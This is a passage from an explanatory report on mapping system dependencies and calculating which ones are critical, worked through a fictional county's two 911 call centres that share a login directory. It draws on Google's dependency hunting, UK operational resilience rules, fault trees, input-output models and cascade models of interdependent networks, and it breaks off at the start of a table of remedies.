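The owner should be someone who would hear about a change, usually someone close to the system rather than a central planner. The PRA expects firms to update their maps at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. For a call centre, significant changes include a new user of a shared system, a new supplier and a new fallback arrangement with a neighbour.

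### Where the information comes from

| Source | What it reveals | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Workarounds, fallbacks, who can order a shutdown | Systems beyond those a person deals with directly |
| Contracts | Suppliers, support hours, grounds for suspending service | Free software, links between the county's own systems |
| Configuration files and program code | Links that exist but carry traffic only rarely | Habits, manual steps, how much load a link carries |
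| Network traffic | Connections in use, including undocumented ones | Rare events, people, buildings |
| Request tracing | The path of a request through many systems | Queued work, programs that drop the trace |
| Past incidents | Ways in which one system has really disrupted another | Faults that have not happened yet or that nobody wrote down |

Interviews go better with narrow questions. A billing clerk probably won't know what emergency services depend on, but can easily say which jobs run overnight at the end of the month.

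An agency can use contracts to get information from suppliers as well as to identify them. SAFECOM and NCSWIC suggest that an agency describe its existing systems and backup equipment needs when it invites bids, and that the service agreement give it the right to see the supplier's continuity plan on request. They also warn that administrators of cloud services often know little about where their data flows. A county that relies only on its contract for such a service may learn little beyond the supplier's name.

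Traffic monitoring can map a running system without changes to its programs, which is useful when a supplier will not let the county alter its dispatch software. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) presents Ripple, a tool that identifies which programs on which machines communicate with each other, including through intermediaries such as load balancers, which spread requests across several machines. It works even if engineers install it on only some of the machines. Ripple follows connections that use the internet protocol TCP, but computers normally set their clocks using another protocol, UDP, so a tool of this kind would probably miss a dependency on a time server.

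A short recording can miss dependencies that programs rarely use. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, a tool recovered all 32 links among 20 services from three minutes of observation. But the researchers built the test system themselves and sent each service a steady stream of requests, and they state that they have no evidence about rarely used paths. If a billing job runs for six hours once a month, a three-minute recording made at a random time has less than a 1% chance of catching it. The county would have to record for at least a month to catch that job, and for a year to catch the annual accounts.

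Reading the code or the settings partly fills this gap, and an AI system can help with the reading. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search across some 6,000 services, which the ride-hailing company ranks by importance. One tool watched the services running. A later one analysed how their programs handle errors, and caught defects on rarely used paths that the first had missed. Together they found 4,155 links where a more important service could fail because a less important one did not respond.

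Bansal and colleagues also counted 62 trillion requests over one week in 2025. About half went from a more important service to a less important one. This figure overstates the danger because, according to their table, about three quarters of those requests went to test systems and other copies outside normal production. Counting connections does not show which are dangerous, so engineers also need to know what the calling service does when it gets no answer. In some cases it made sense to correct the ranking, and Uber moved about 200 services into a class that it keeps running during a regional failure.

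Disagreements between sources are worth investigating. A link that appears in the settings but not in a month of traffic may be obsolete, or it may be a fallback that nobody has used since it was installed.

### Google's search for risky dependencies

*Hunting for Risky Dependencies* (Klein and Klein, 2024) describes how Google looked for internal systems that the public had come to rely on without the systems' owners knowing. Its example is Google Maps, which has thousands of components. When a shop owner changes the shop's web address, the change waits in a queue for moderation and then enters a central database called the Canonical Store. The database sends the change to serving systems around the world, which answer the public's requests.

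Google designed the serving systems to respond quickly and reliably everywhere. It designed the Canonical Store, which the public was never supposed to depend on, to take in large numbers of changes, and kept the store's copies close together so that they would update quickly.

At the beginning of 2022, Google found that customers of its payment service, Google Pay, relied on a data store called the Canonical Store. When they opened a past purchase on the transaction history page, the page fetched the merchant's name, location and website from the store. The store's owners did not know this, and felt free to experiment because they believed an outage would not directly affect the public.

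The search for other such cases has four steps:

1. List every service that the public's requests rely on.
2. List every service that Google did not design for that role.
3. Find the services that appear on both lists.
4. Work out which links to remove so that the public's requests no longer rely on those services.

For the first step, Google's engineers attach a tag called "originator" to each request, identifying where it began. This is Google's public entry point for requests from the public, or the internal job that started the request. Each service passes the tag on when it calls another, and Google records which service made each call and which received it. Engineers then keep only the records with a public originator, which leaves the services and links that public requests use. OpenTelemetry, a widely used toolkit for monitoring software, can carry such a tag, so other organisations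 can use this method if their programs pass the tag along.

People have to do the second step by hand because no tag shows what a designer intended. Klein and Klein ask whether the data is fit for the public, whether the owner knows about the public uses and considers them during development, whether the owner monitors those uses when releasing changes, and whether the reliability target is high enough. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the service is a candidate for isolation.

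About 30 services across Google's search, advertising and commerce businesses turned out to depend on internal-only parts of Maps. The remedies are to move the caller to a more suitable system, make the dependency optional so that the caller can work without it, or remove the dependency. Google Pay switched to the serving systems, and Google moved most of the others or made their dependencies optional. Klein and Klein do not say how many outages this prevented, which would be hard to know. But Google had good monitoring and still found about 30 unexpected dependencies on one product, so a county that relies on its staff's memory probably has a few it doesn't know about.

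The tag can get lost when a program queues work for later or hands it to a separate pool of workers inside the program. At Google, these were the two most common reasons for losing it. Losing the tag at queues is a serious gap, because engineers often add queues specifically to keep two systems apart.

That separation had failed in an earlier Maps outage. A queue was supposed to protect merchants from trouble in the moderation system, but it used the same database as moderation. When the database had problems, 12% of merchants could not create a listing and 1% could not edit one. Even with a tag that never got lost, the map might have been incomplete, because moderation's own work on the database begins inside Google, and a filter that keeps only public requests discards those records. Engineers would see that the public relied on the database, but not which internal jobs could overload it.

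A county usually cannot add tags to a supplier's dispatch software, but it can follow the same four steps on paper. Staff write down everything a 911 call passes through and everything the county treats as office equipment, then compare the two lists.

### What UK financial regulators require

Britain requires banks, insurers, payment companies and some other financial firms to map their dependencies. Each firm draws up a short list of important business services, meaning those whose interruption could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. It then maps what each service needs and tests whether the service could survive severe but plausible disruptions. The firm's board must approve the list and the tolerances for disruption. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had three years to show that they could keep their services within those tolerances.

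According to the PRA, payroll and human resources do not belong on the list by themselves, and they enter the map only if an important service needs them. The PRA gives the example of a trade that cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it. The map should then include the clearance process but not the rest of the department.

The FCA rule likewise covers whatever is "necessary to deliver" the service, so both regulators are mainly asking firms to map what a service needs. They also want the map to expose vulnerabilities, and the FCA's guidance includes any supplier relationship that could push a firm past its tolerance, so a careful firm would look for sources of disruption too. But a firm could list everything the service needs and still leave out an office program that runs on the same server as its payment system.

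The regulators' reviews suggest that firms find it difficult even to identify their important services and decide how much disruption to tolerate. Before the 2025 deadline, the FCA found that many firms gave little reason for the tolerances they had chosen. A few had left services off their lists because customers could go to a competitor. The county would make the same mistake if it left centre A off its map because centre B could take the calls.

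A year after the deadline, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress overall. Some maps still focused too heavily on technology, and gaps in supplier mapping could hide vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026). Some firms said they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this properly. Another law firm's summary, HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, adds that some reported few or no vulnerabilities with little evidence. The better firms used several data sources, named an owner for each part of the map, and checked whether too many essential staff worked in one place.

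The FCA reports in *CrowdStrike outage* that firms that had mapped their important services could restore the most important ones first. Firms that had also mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, quickly saw where they were exposed. This is useful evidence from a real emergency, but the FCA is praising rules it wrote, it gives no figures, and firms that map carefully are probably better prepared in other ways.

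Regulators will also collect more of this information. From 18 March 2027, the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) and matching FCA rules will require firms to report certain incidents and their most important supplier arrangements.

### A map for the fictional county

The county's call centres A and B are in different towns and have separate phone lines and dispatch servers. But dispatchers in both centres sign in through the county's single login directory, and so does the utility office that sends out water bills.

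Once a month, the billing program processes every customer account and rechecks its permissions with the directory for each one, though a single check would be enough. The checks overload the directory, and other users' sign-ins time out. Night-shift dispatchers don't notice, because they signed in hours earlier. If the run is still going when the shift changes, the day shift can't sign in at either centre.

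| From | Arrow | To |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre A | needs | Dispatch software A |
| Call centre B | needs | Dispatch software B |
| Dispatch software A | needs | Login directory |
| Dispatch software B | needs | Login directory |
| Login directory | needs | Server, power, correct clock |
| Utility billing | needs | Login directory |
| Utility billing | can disrupt | Login directory |

Without the last row, a backward trace from call centre A follows the "needs" arrows to dispatch software A, then to the login directory, then to the server, its power and its clock, where it ends. The trace misses billing because billing's arrow points to the directory, and the trace follows only arrows leading out of the directory. Starting from B gives the same result.

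Adding more detail to the map, even every cable and subcontractor, would not reveal a chain of needs from dispatch to billing, because dispatch does not need billing. If the county shut the billing office for a year, dispatchers could still sign in every day, and they would sign in faster on the one morning a month when billing now slows them down.

With the last row restored, the mapper asks what each item needs and what can disrupt it. Asking what can disrupt the directory leads to billing. The map now shows a path from the water bills to both call centres, so moving from A to B will not help on the morning after a billing run.

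A map of needs is still valuable because it shows that both centres rely on one directory. But it could lead to the wrong repair. A county that knew only about the shared directory might buy a second directory server in case the first broke down. If the billing program sent its checks to both servers, it could overload both, much as the medical alarms overwhelmed Telstra's main database and its backup. A county that also knew about the billing program could consider other repairs, such as limiting the program's requests. To decide which repair to pay for, the county also needs figures for how often the billing run overlaps a change of shift and how long the trouble lasts.

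The county could find this dependency in several ways before it did any harm. The directory's logs would show slow sign-ins at the same time each month. The help desk may have old complaints from librarians who could not log in that morning. Somebody in the billing office knows when the monthly run starts. None of these people works for the 911 service, so the "who else uses it" field helps the mapper work out whom to ask.

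### Objections to mapping

A dependency map can be out of date before anyone finishes it. Klein and Klein acknowledge that a full register of services can take years to complete, and that new dependencies appear in the meantime. A yearly review cannot keep up with systems that change every week. It works better to make updating the map part of each change, so that nobody can connect a new program to the login directory without adding a line to the directory's record.

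Uber has automated this kind of check. Before a new version of an important service goes into general use, a test blocks its traffic to less important services for five minutes and checks for problems. Bansal and colleagues report that the test caught three new unsafe dependencies in 45 days, at about 8,000 releases a week, or roughly one in 17,000 releases. They credit the low number to the code analysis, which catches most problems earlier. A county has far fewer engineers than Uber, but it also makes far fewer changes. Dating each entry in the map also helps, because readers can see which parts may be out of date.

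Suppliers may refuse to say how their systems work, sometimes reasonably, because the details can be commercially sensitive. The NCSC advises customers to explain how they will use the information and who will see it. It also recommends contract terms that require the main suppliers to share information about their own supply chains. A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Afterwards, a small county may get little more than general assurances from a large phone company.

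Those assurances are not enough by themselves. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (2026), Charlotte Gerken and Laura Wallis of the PRA told bank chief executives to understand the whole chain of dependencies, including subcontractors, and to do their own testing where possible. The PRA does not insist on seeing suppliers' maps if other evidence is enough. A county can often manage with narrow questions, such as whether the main and backup sites run the same security software, or what happens to an emergency call if the accounting server stops. If a supplier refuses to answer, the county at least knows where it needs its own fallback.

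A complete map would show an attacker what to break, which is the most serious objection to making one. The NCSC agrees that this information is an attractive target and says it should be kept in a secure store. But intruders who already control a network can discover much of the same information by watching the traffic, as the engineers' tools do. Without a map, the defenders may know less than the intruders about how the systems connect. In Suffolk County, officials shut down everything partly because they could not tell what was safe to leave running.

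A sensible compromise is to limit who can see the whole map, give each owner only the part that concerns them, and never store passwords in it. Security staff may also want to keep the map behind the county's normal login. Staff couldn't open it if the directory behind that login failed, so each call centre also needs a current printed copy in a locked cabinet.

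## How to calculate which systems are critical

The county's map shows which systems can affect its two call centres, but it doesn't rank them. A system is critical if the service can be interrupted for longer than the public can tolerate when that system stops or malfunctions. The simplest methods for finding these systems need only the map. Others need failure records, economic statistics or a simulated power grid, and a county is more likely to read the results of those methods than to run them itself.

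### Which systems can reach the service

When staff traced backwards to draw the map, they listed the systems that can reach the service. If they missed nothing, no other system can stop the service. But many of the listed systems cannot stop it on their own. For example, call centre A is on the list, but when it fails, call centre B takes over and callers still get an answer.

To shorten the list, staff have to record how each item depends on its supports. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases. An item may need all of its supports, need at least one, or tolerate losing a fixed number or a fixed share of them. The public needs at least one of the county's centres, while each centre needs its phone lines, its dispatch server and the login directory together. A radio system with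 ten towers might tolerate the loss of any two.

Staff can then cross out one item at a time and check whether the service still works. Crossing out the login directory, its server, its power or its clock stops both centres, so all four are single points of failure. Crossing out the utility billing program stops neither centre, but a billing run could still overload the directory during a shift change. Staff therefore also have to consider how each system could disrupt the others.

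### Small sets that stop the service together

Crossing out one item at a time misses combinations of failures, such as a cut cable at A on the day B's server breaks. Engineers find these with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and breaks it down into causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the unwanted event. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logical language for fault trees, calls a cut set minimal if no smaller part of it would cause the event.

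For the county, the unwanted event is that neither centre can handle 911 calls. Suppose a centre has to hand over its calls if it loses either its phone lines or its dispatch server. To find the cut sets, staff write the unwanted event on one line, then keep replacing each event with its causes until only basic failures remain. Causes under an AND gate stay together on the line, while each cause under an OR gate gets its own copy of the line. Staff then delete any line that contains every failure on a shorter line.

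| Minimal cut set | Failures in the set |
|---|---|
| Login directory | 1 |
| Directory's server | 1 |
| Directory's power | 1 |
| Directory's clock | 1 |
| Billing overload during a shift change | 1 |
| Phone lines A, phone lines B | 2 |
| Phone lines A, dispatch server B | 2 |
| Dispatch server A, phone lines B | 2 |
| Dispatch server A, dispatch server B | 2 |

The list also helps staff check the tree. *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from the power industry research institute EPRI, recommends looking at whether the list omits any single points of failure and whether it has the expected symmetry. The county's centres have the same design, so if "phone lines A, dispatch server B" appeared without "phone lines B, dispatch server A", someone would have drawn a gate wrongly.

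Short sets usually deserve attention first. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), a paper on nuclear power stations, ranks sets purely by length, on the assumption that probabilities don't matter and longer sets occur less often. Ranking by length alone can mislead, because two items that are each down 5% of the time, independently, are down together 0.25% of the time, more often than a single item that is down 0.1% of the time.

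A tree can also hide a shared cause, because it shows two copies of the same software as separate items. The nuclear method therefore adds the common fault as an item of its own. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) did this for equipment that shows operators when to shut down a reactor. The analysis found 43 single software failures that could each defeat both of the equipment's redundant divisions, because the divisions were so similar in design. The study left out three other backup systems, so these failures are weaknesses in only one layer of the reactor's protection. If both dispatch servers run the same security software, the county should add a line for it to its list, because one bad update could crash both.

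### How often both centres will be down

Staff can find the cut sets from the map alone, but to calculate how often the service will fail, they also need a probability for every basic failure in the tree, as *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) explains. The usual figure is unavailability, the share of time an item doesn't work. An item with an unavailability of 0.001 works 99.9% of the time and is down for 8.76 hours a year, according to Google's *Availability Table*.

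Suppose that A and B are each unavailable 0.001 of the time because of their own faults, and that either can take all the county's calls. If their faults are independent, the share of time for which both are down is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or about 32 seconds a year. Now add the shared login directory, also unavailable 0.001 of the time, and assume for the moment that both centres stop whenever it does. The service works only if the directory works and at least one centre works, so its unavailability is

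1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001,

or about 8.8 hours a year. One shared component has made the result roughly a thousand times worse. The county paid for two centres and gets about the availability of one.

The 32 seconds depend on several assumptions, and each is easy to break:

- A fault at A tells you nothing about whether B is working.
- The directory's faults are unrelated to faults at either centre.
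- B does not become more likely to fail when it takes A's calls.
- Calls move from one centre to the other at once.

Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) give a similar warning about stored data in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an account of how Google sets reliability targets. If failures were independent, three copies that are each available 99.9% of the time would all be unavailable one billionth of the time. In practice "the correlation is never zero", so all three are unavailable far more often than that, though still much less often than a single copy. Distance does not guarantee independence either, since two different systems in one town may fail together less often than two copies of the same system in different states.

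Even a small overlap between the centres' faults can greatly increase the time both are down. If a tenth of each centre's downtime comes from causes that hit both, such as a regional blackout, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, even with a directory that never fails. Slow switching also leaves calls from part of the county unanswered. If A fails nine times a year and staff need five minutes each time to redirect its calls, people in A's area get no answer for a total of 45 minutes a year. In the 2014 outage in the United States, the switch to the second routing centre took about six hours.

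The inputs are uncertain too. A directory that fails on average once every three years, for 26 hours, has an unavailability of 0.001. A two-year log has about an even chance of containing no failures, in which case the county would conclude that the directory was perfectly reliable. It is safer to try several plausible figures and see whether the ranking changes. In this example it hardly changes. Even if the directory were ten times as reliable, it would still account for 99% of the downtime.

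People may also dislike the answer. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more of them until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Which item contributes most

Once the tree has numbers, staff can calculate how much each item matters. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of University of Nottingham lecture slides, covers two common measures, Birnbaum importance and Fussell-Vesely importance. The EPRI tutorial adds a third, risk achievement worth. The table applies them to the county's example.

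| Measure | Question it answers | Login directory | Call centre A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | If the item's unavailability rises by a small amount, what fraction of the rise reaches the service? | Almost 1 | About 0.001 |
| Fussell–Vesely | What share of the service's downtime involves this item? | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Risk achievement worth | By what factor does downtime grow if the item is certain to be out of action? | About 1,000 | About 2 |

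All three measures rank the directory first, but they can disagree about an item that almost never fails. If the directory's clock is wrong for only 32 seconds a year, it contributes about 0.1% of the downtime, the same as a whole call centre, and a manager who looked only at that share might stop maintaining it. Its risk achievement worth is still about 1,000, because both centres stop if the clock goes wrong and stays wrong. The old time server that disrupted Telstra's mobile network in 2026 was this kind of item. A county can use the share of downtime to find where past trouble came from, and the other two measures to find where an unexpected failure would do most harm.

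### How long the service can wait

Dispatchers who have already signed in can often keep working without the directory until the next shift arrives, so the figure of 8.8 hours, which counts all of the directory's downtime as time without 911, can be too high. Suppose shifts change every eight hours, the old shift goes home on time, and the directory's 8.76 hours of downtime come as separate one-hour failures at random times. Only one failure in eight will include a shift change, which on average will come halfway through the hour. The directory then stops the service for about 33 minutes a year. If the same downtime came in one long failure, it would always include a shift change and would stop the service for nearly five hours on average.

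So staff need to compare how long each item's failures usually last with how long the service can manage without it, which the map already records. A failure does harm only for the time it runs past that limit. If dispatchers can manage without the electronic roster for a day, a ten-hour failure does no harm. If callers can wait only a minute for the phone routing to recover, a one-hour failure does harm for 59 minutes. The roster therefore ranks below the routing, even though it was down for ten times as long.

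A cyberattack can reverse this order. Suffolk County's police worked without their dispatch software for two weeks. If the county lost its roster for that long, the printed copy would be out of date for the last 13 days. The ranking should therefore include at least one long outage as well as the typical one.

Lost time is another reason to put the billing program near the top of the list. Suppose its monthly run overlaps a shift change four times a year, and the day shift has to wait 90 minutes each time (both figures are invented). The county then loses six hours of emergency service a year to billing, compared with 33 minutes to the directory's own one-hour faults. This could happen even if the billing program were available 100% of the time, so when a system can disrupt others, staff should count how often it causes trouble instead of measuring its own availability.

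### The ten-times rule

Engineers often need a reliability target for a dependency before they have enough data for a fault tree. Google's rule of thumb is that a dependency should be about ten times as reliable as the service that uses it. Treynor and colleagues call this the "rule of the extra 9", because a service that aims for 99.99% availability needs dependencies that offer 99.999%.

The calculation starts with how much downtime the service's owner will accept. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for about 53 minutes a year. Suppose its owner allows half of this for the service's own faults and half for its critical dependencies, the systems whose failure makes the service fail too. A typical service at Google has five to ten of these. If they share their half equally, each can be down for only a twentieth to a tenth as long as the service.

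Treynor and colleagues work through an example with five such dependencies. Together they use up 26 minutes of allowed downtime a year, which leaves 27 for the service's own faults. Its engineers expect one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of users, equivalent to 1.6 full outages. They therefore have about 17 minutes to deal with each: two for an alarm to go off, five for someone to start work and ten to end the disruption. Intrado's first alarms in 2014 came an hour after the failure, so its service would have missed such a target before anyone started looking for the fault.

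A dependency's own dependencies need the same availability target as the dependency itself, not another nine at every level. The directory's clock, for example, has the same target as the directory because either one can stop the service. Staff should also count each dependency once, however many times it appears on the map. Both dispatch servers need the directory, but a directory failure causes only one outage.

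If the county wants at least one centre to be working 99.99% of the time, the rule allows the directory about five minutes of failure a year. The directory's 8.8 hours is about a hundred times that. This gap is worth discussing with the directory's owner before the next outage. The owner may reasonably reply that nobody asked for such reliability, since the directory was meant for librarians and payroll clerks.

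The rule is too lenient when a service has many critical dependencies. If fifty dependencies were each down for a tenth of the service's permitted downtime, their failures would add up to five times the permitted total. The rule is too strict for a dependency such as the roster, which the service can do without for a day, and it gives no target for the billing program.

### Failures that spread through an economy

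Officials who plan for a whole region can't draw a fault tree of every company in it. The inoperability input-output model works with industries instead. It adapts a method for which the economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel prize in 1973, and which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. Haimes and Jiang applied the idea to failures in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001). The central equation is

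q = Aq + c.

Here q lists each industry's inoperability, which *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) defines as the share of planned output that the industry fails to produce. The list c gives the direct damage from the original event. In the table A, the entry in row i and column j gives the effect of industry j's inoperability on industry i.

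Take two industries, telecommunications first and electricity second, with

A = [[0, 0.6], [0.1, 0]] and c = (0, 0.2).

A storm has removed 20% of the electricity supply. Telecommunications loses 0.6 times as much, or 12%. The grid uses telecommunications for control, so it loses a further 0.1 × 12%, or 1.2%, which brings its loss to 21.2%. That raises the loss in telecommunications to 12.7%. The losses soon settle at about q = (0.13, 0.21), or 13% for telecommunications and 21% for the grid.

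Solving the equation directly, as q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, gives the same answer. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) notes that the losses settle like this only if A is stable, meaning that the knock-on effects die out. In the example, a loss shrinks to 6% of its size each time it passes from one industry to the other and back, because 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The hard part is finding the numbers in A, which most users take from national accounts. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic* (2025) describes how to calculate them by multiplying each purchase figure by the buyer's output and dividing by the seller's. The result is the share of the seller's output that the buyer takes. If power companies buy half of all coal and shut down completely, the coal industry loses half its sales.

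The standard version therefore follows lost customers, not lost supplies. In Haimes's model of a large power cut, the industries with the highest inoperability included coal and rail transport, presumably because power stations buy coal and railways carry it. This is the wrong direction for an emergency service, because the county wants to know what happens to the call centre when the phone company fails, and the accounts would show how much income the phone company loses when the call centre closes. Somebody would have to estimate figures for lost supplies, such as the 0.6 and 0.1 above, from engineering knowledge or past outages.

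Dietzenbacher and Miller objected in 2015 that the model adds nothing to ordinary input-output analysis. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) shows algebraically that running Leontief's original model and dividing the losses by normal output gives the same q. The objection is correct, though it concerns the model's novelty more than its usefulness. A percentage is easier to discuss than a sum of money, but it depends on all the older method's assumptions. Haimes lists several: nothing changes over time, effects grow in proportion to their causes, and buyers do not switch to substitutes. A call centre with a generator breaks the second assumption, because in a power cut it works normally until the fuel runs out and then stops completely.

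A more basic problem is that the model averages results across a whole region, which can hide single points of failure. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) acknowledges that the model "may overlook geographically-concentrated risks". Suppose a state has 100 call centres of equal size, and a failed login directory stops the only two in one county. Call-answering is then 2% inoperable across the state but 100% inoperable in that county. Later versions divide the economy into regions and follow recovery over time, which helps with large disasters. But the regional data that Haimes used covered 37 industries and went no lower than a county, so a login directory would not have had its own entry.

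The model suits the questions it was built to answer. In the power-cut study, for example, restoring electricity in 30 days instead of 60 saved about $12 billion. Haimes said his case studies concerned large financial effects "as opposed to life or death". A state could use such results to choose between regional investments, but a low figure for emergency services would not mean that a county is safe.

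### Two networks that collapse together

Physicists have studied how the pattern of connections alone affects a failure. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known model. Its example is a power network, whose nodes are power stations, and a communication network, whose nodes are computers. Each computer depends on one power station for electricity, and that station depends on the same computer for control. The links within each network are random.

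The model has two rules. If a node fails, its partner in the other network fails too. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network, even if nothing has damaged it. The failure then spreads in rounds:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The loss of those stations cuts others off from the main power network, so these fail too, along with their computers.
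3. The loss of those computers breaks up the communication network. More computers become isolated and fail, and take their power stations with them.
4. The process repeats until no more nodes become isolated or nothing is left.

Suppose each node has four links on average and 40% of the power stations fail at the start. The equations in Buldyrev and colleagues' paper show 60% of nodes still working after the initial failures, then 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% after successive rounds. The losses get smaller for several rounds, then grow again until both networks have completely broken up, so the slowdown might be mistaken for the start of a recovery.

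As nodes fail in a single network of this type, its largest connected group shrinks gradually, reaching zero when the share of nodes left after the initial failures falls to 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. Two interdependent networks collapse abruptly and much sooner, at 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected group until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the interdependent pair collapses after initial failures of only about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops from about 31% to practically none.

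In the model, a few hubs with very many links make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner in the other network and fail with it. In a single network, such hubs improve resistance to random failures, because most failures miss them.

It is plausible that two networks can each look robust and still be fragile together, and that the damage may give little warning before it becomes total. Qian and colleagues connect the model to the blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003, when power failures disabled communications and the loss of communications hindered the repair of the grid. The model's exact threshold is less plausible for real systems, because it depends on rules that few of them follow.

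### Why connections alone can mislead

*Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) calls the assumptions about how the two networks connect "somewhat unrealistic", since every node has exactly one partner, chosen at random. Real control equipment often has a battery and several possible suppliers. Failures in a power grid also spread differently. When a line fails, the current immediately takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away, not directly connected to the first.

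Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared two ways of estimating the damage when parts of an electricity grid fail. They used data from 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States and removed up to ten nodes at a time. For each case they calculated the loss of connections between customers and power stations, then simulated the flow of electricity to estimate the size of the resulting blackout.

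The two results agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For random failures, the correlation was 0.21. Many cases that broke less than 10% of the connections produced very large blackouts. The two methods also gave different results for which nodes most needed protection. The worst attack measured by lost connections was on the nodes with the most links, while the worst in the simulated blackouts was on the nodes that carried the most power. Removing ten of these high-power nodes blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. The simulation was a simplification, but unlike the connection measures, it included the physical process that makes blackouts spread.

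Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested the model of Buldyrev and colleagues more directly. They connected a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network and made 5% of the nodes fail. They then varied how many grid nodes were linked to the communication network, under four sets of rules.

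| Model | What happens between the networks | Effect of adding links |
|---|---|---|
| Connections only | Failures spread in both directions, and the links do nothing useful | More damage |
| Ideal smart grid | Communications survive a blackout and help operators relieve overloaded lines | Less damage |
| Non-ideal smart grid | As above, but communications may fail where power fails | Less damage |
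| Vulnerable smart grid | Losing communications also immediately stops the local power equipment | More damage |

In the two middle cases, the links did more good than harm because operators could use them to stop an overload from spreading. The outcome depended on whether losing the link also stopped the equipment. Korkali and colleagues regard the last case as unrealistic for power grids because engineers normally design grids to prevent it. It seems more realistic for a call centre where nobody can sign in without the login directory.

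The simple model did rank five network shapes by fragility in nearly the same order as the power simulation. Hines worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. But the objection doesn't depend only on their numbers, because a model that includes only the harm a link can do will always make cutting that link look beneficial.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) found that a moderate number of links between two networks can best protect one of them from large cascades. In the model, a node that exceeds its load limit passes its load to its neighbours, which may then exceed theirs. A few links to a second network give the first somewhere to send its excess. Raising the share of nodes with such a link from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade affecting more than half of the first network by 70%. With still more links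 the chance rose again, because the second network's overloads could reach the first more easily and the larger combined system held more load to pass around. The largest cascades across both networks together also grew.

The 70% comes from simulations of random networks and would not apply to a particular grid, let alone to 911. Korkali and colleagues found no such middle point in their models, where either no links or as many as possible worked best. Still, Brummitt's mechanism resembles the way call centres share calls. A centre with spare staff can take overflow calls from a busy neighbour. But if every centre in the state sends its overflow to the next one, a storm that overloads one could overload them all. Which outcome is more likely depends on each centre's spare capacity, which its fallback agreements should already state.

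### Systems that still work, but badly

Most of these methods treat a system as either working or failed, although many real failures are partial. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) extends the inoperability model to infrastructures that can be partly working and whose condition changes over time. The 2026 simulation by Ganbold and colleagues classifies each part of a power and communication system as fully operating, partly operating or failed. A rule for each part determines its state from the states of the parts it needs, and the computer applies the rules repeatedly until no state changes.

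The extra state changes how the model represents a disaster. In the scenario based on outages along the US East Coast, many parts of the system ended up in reduced operation. The Gulf Coast scenario started with complete failures, because past outages there had been more severe, and it left more parts completely out of action. A model with only two states would have had to count the East Coast's damaged equipment as either fully working or failed.

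Ganbold and colleagues also calculated which parts were most worth protecting, by keeping each one fully working in turn and measuring how much the damage fell. They compared this ranking with one based only on connections. Twelve of the top 15 parts appeared on both lists, but only two had the same rank, so connections alone were enough to find most of the important parts but not to put them in order. Protecting some communication equipment made almost no difference, apparently because it was on a ring where messages could travel the other way round. The simulation used a standard test grid with 118 main nodes rather than a real grid, so a county can't use the ranking to decide which substation to protect.

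A county can account for reduced operation with much simpler arithmetic. In the earlier example, ten call-takers can handle 200 calls an hour with the dispatch software, but only 120 when working on paper. If 80 calls arrive in an hour, losing the software slows the service but leaves nobody waiting for long. At 150 calls an hour, the queue grows by 30 callers every hour, even though an availability report would show the centre as open. The software's place in the ranking depends on how busy the centre is, so staff should calculate it for the busiest hour they expect.

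## How to remove a dangerous dependency and test the result

The calculations for the fictional county show that it loses about six hours of emergency service a year to its monthly billing run, and that both call centres have problems when nobody can sign in through the login directory. The county could buy equipment to protect these links, but removing a link is usually cheaper and leaves nothing to maintain.

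### Six remedies

The first three remedies in the table are Google's, and all of them require changing the program that makes the request. A county that rents its dispatch software often cannot do that, so the table also lists three others, with the most desirable first.

| Remedy | Example in the county | Main cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
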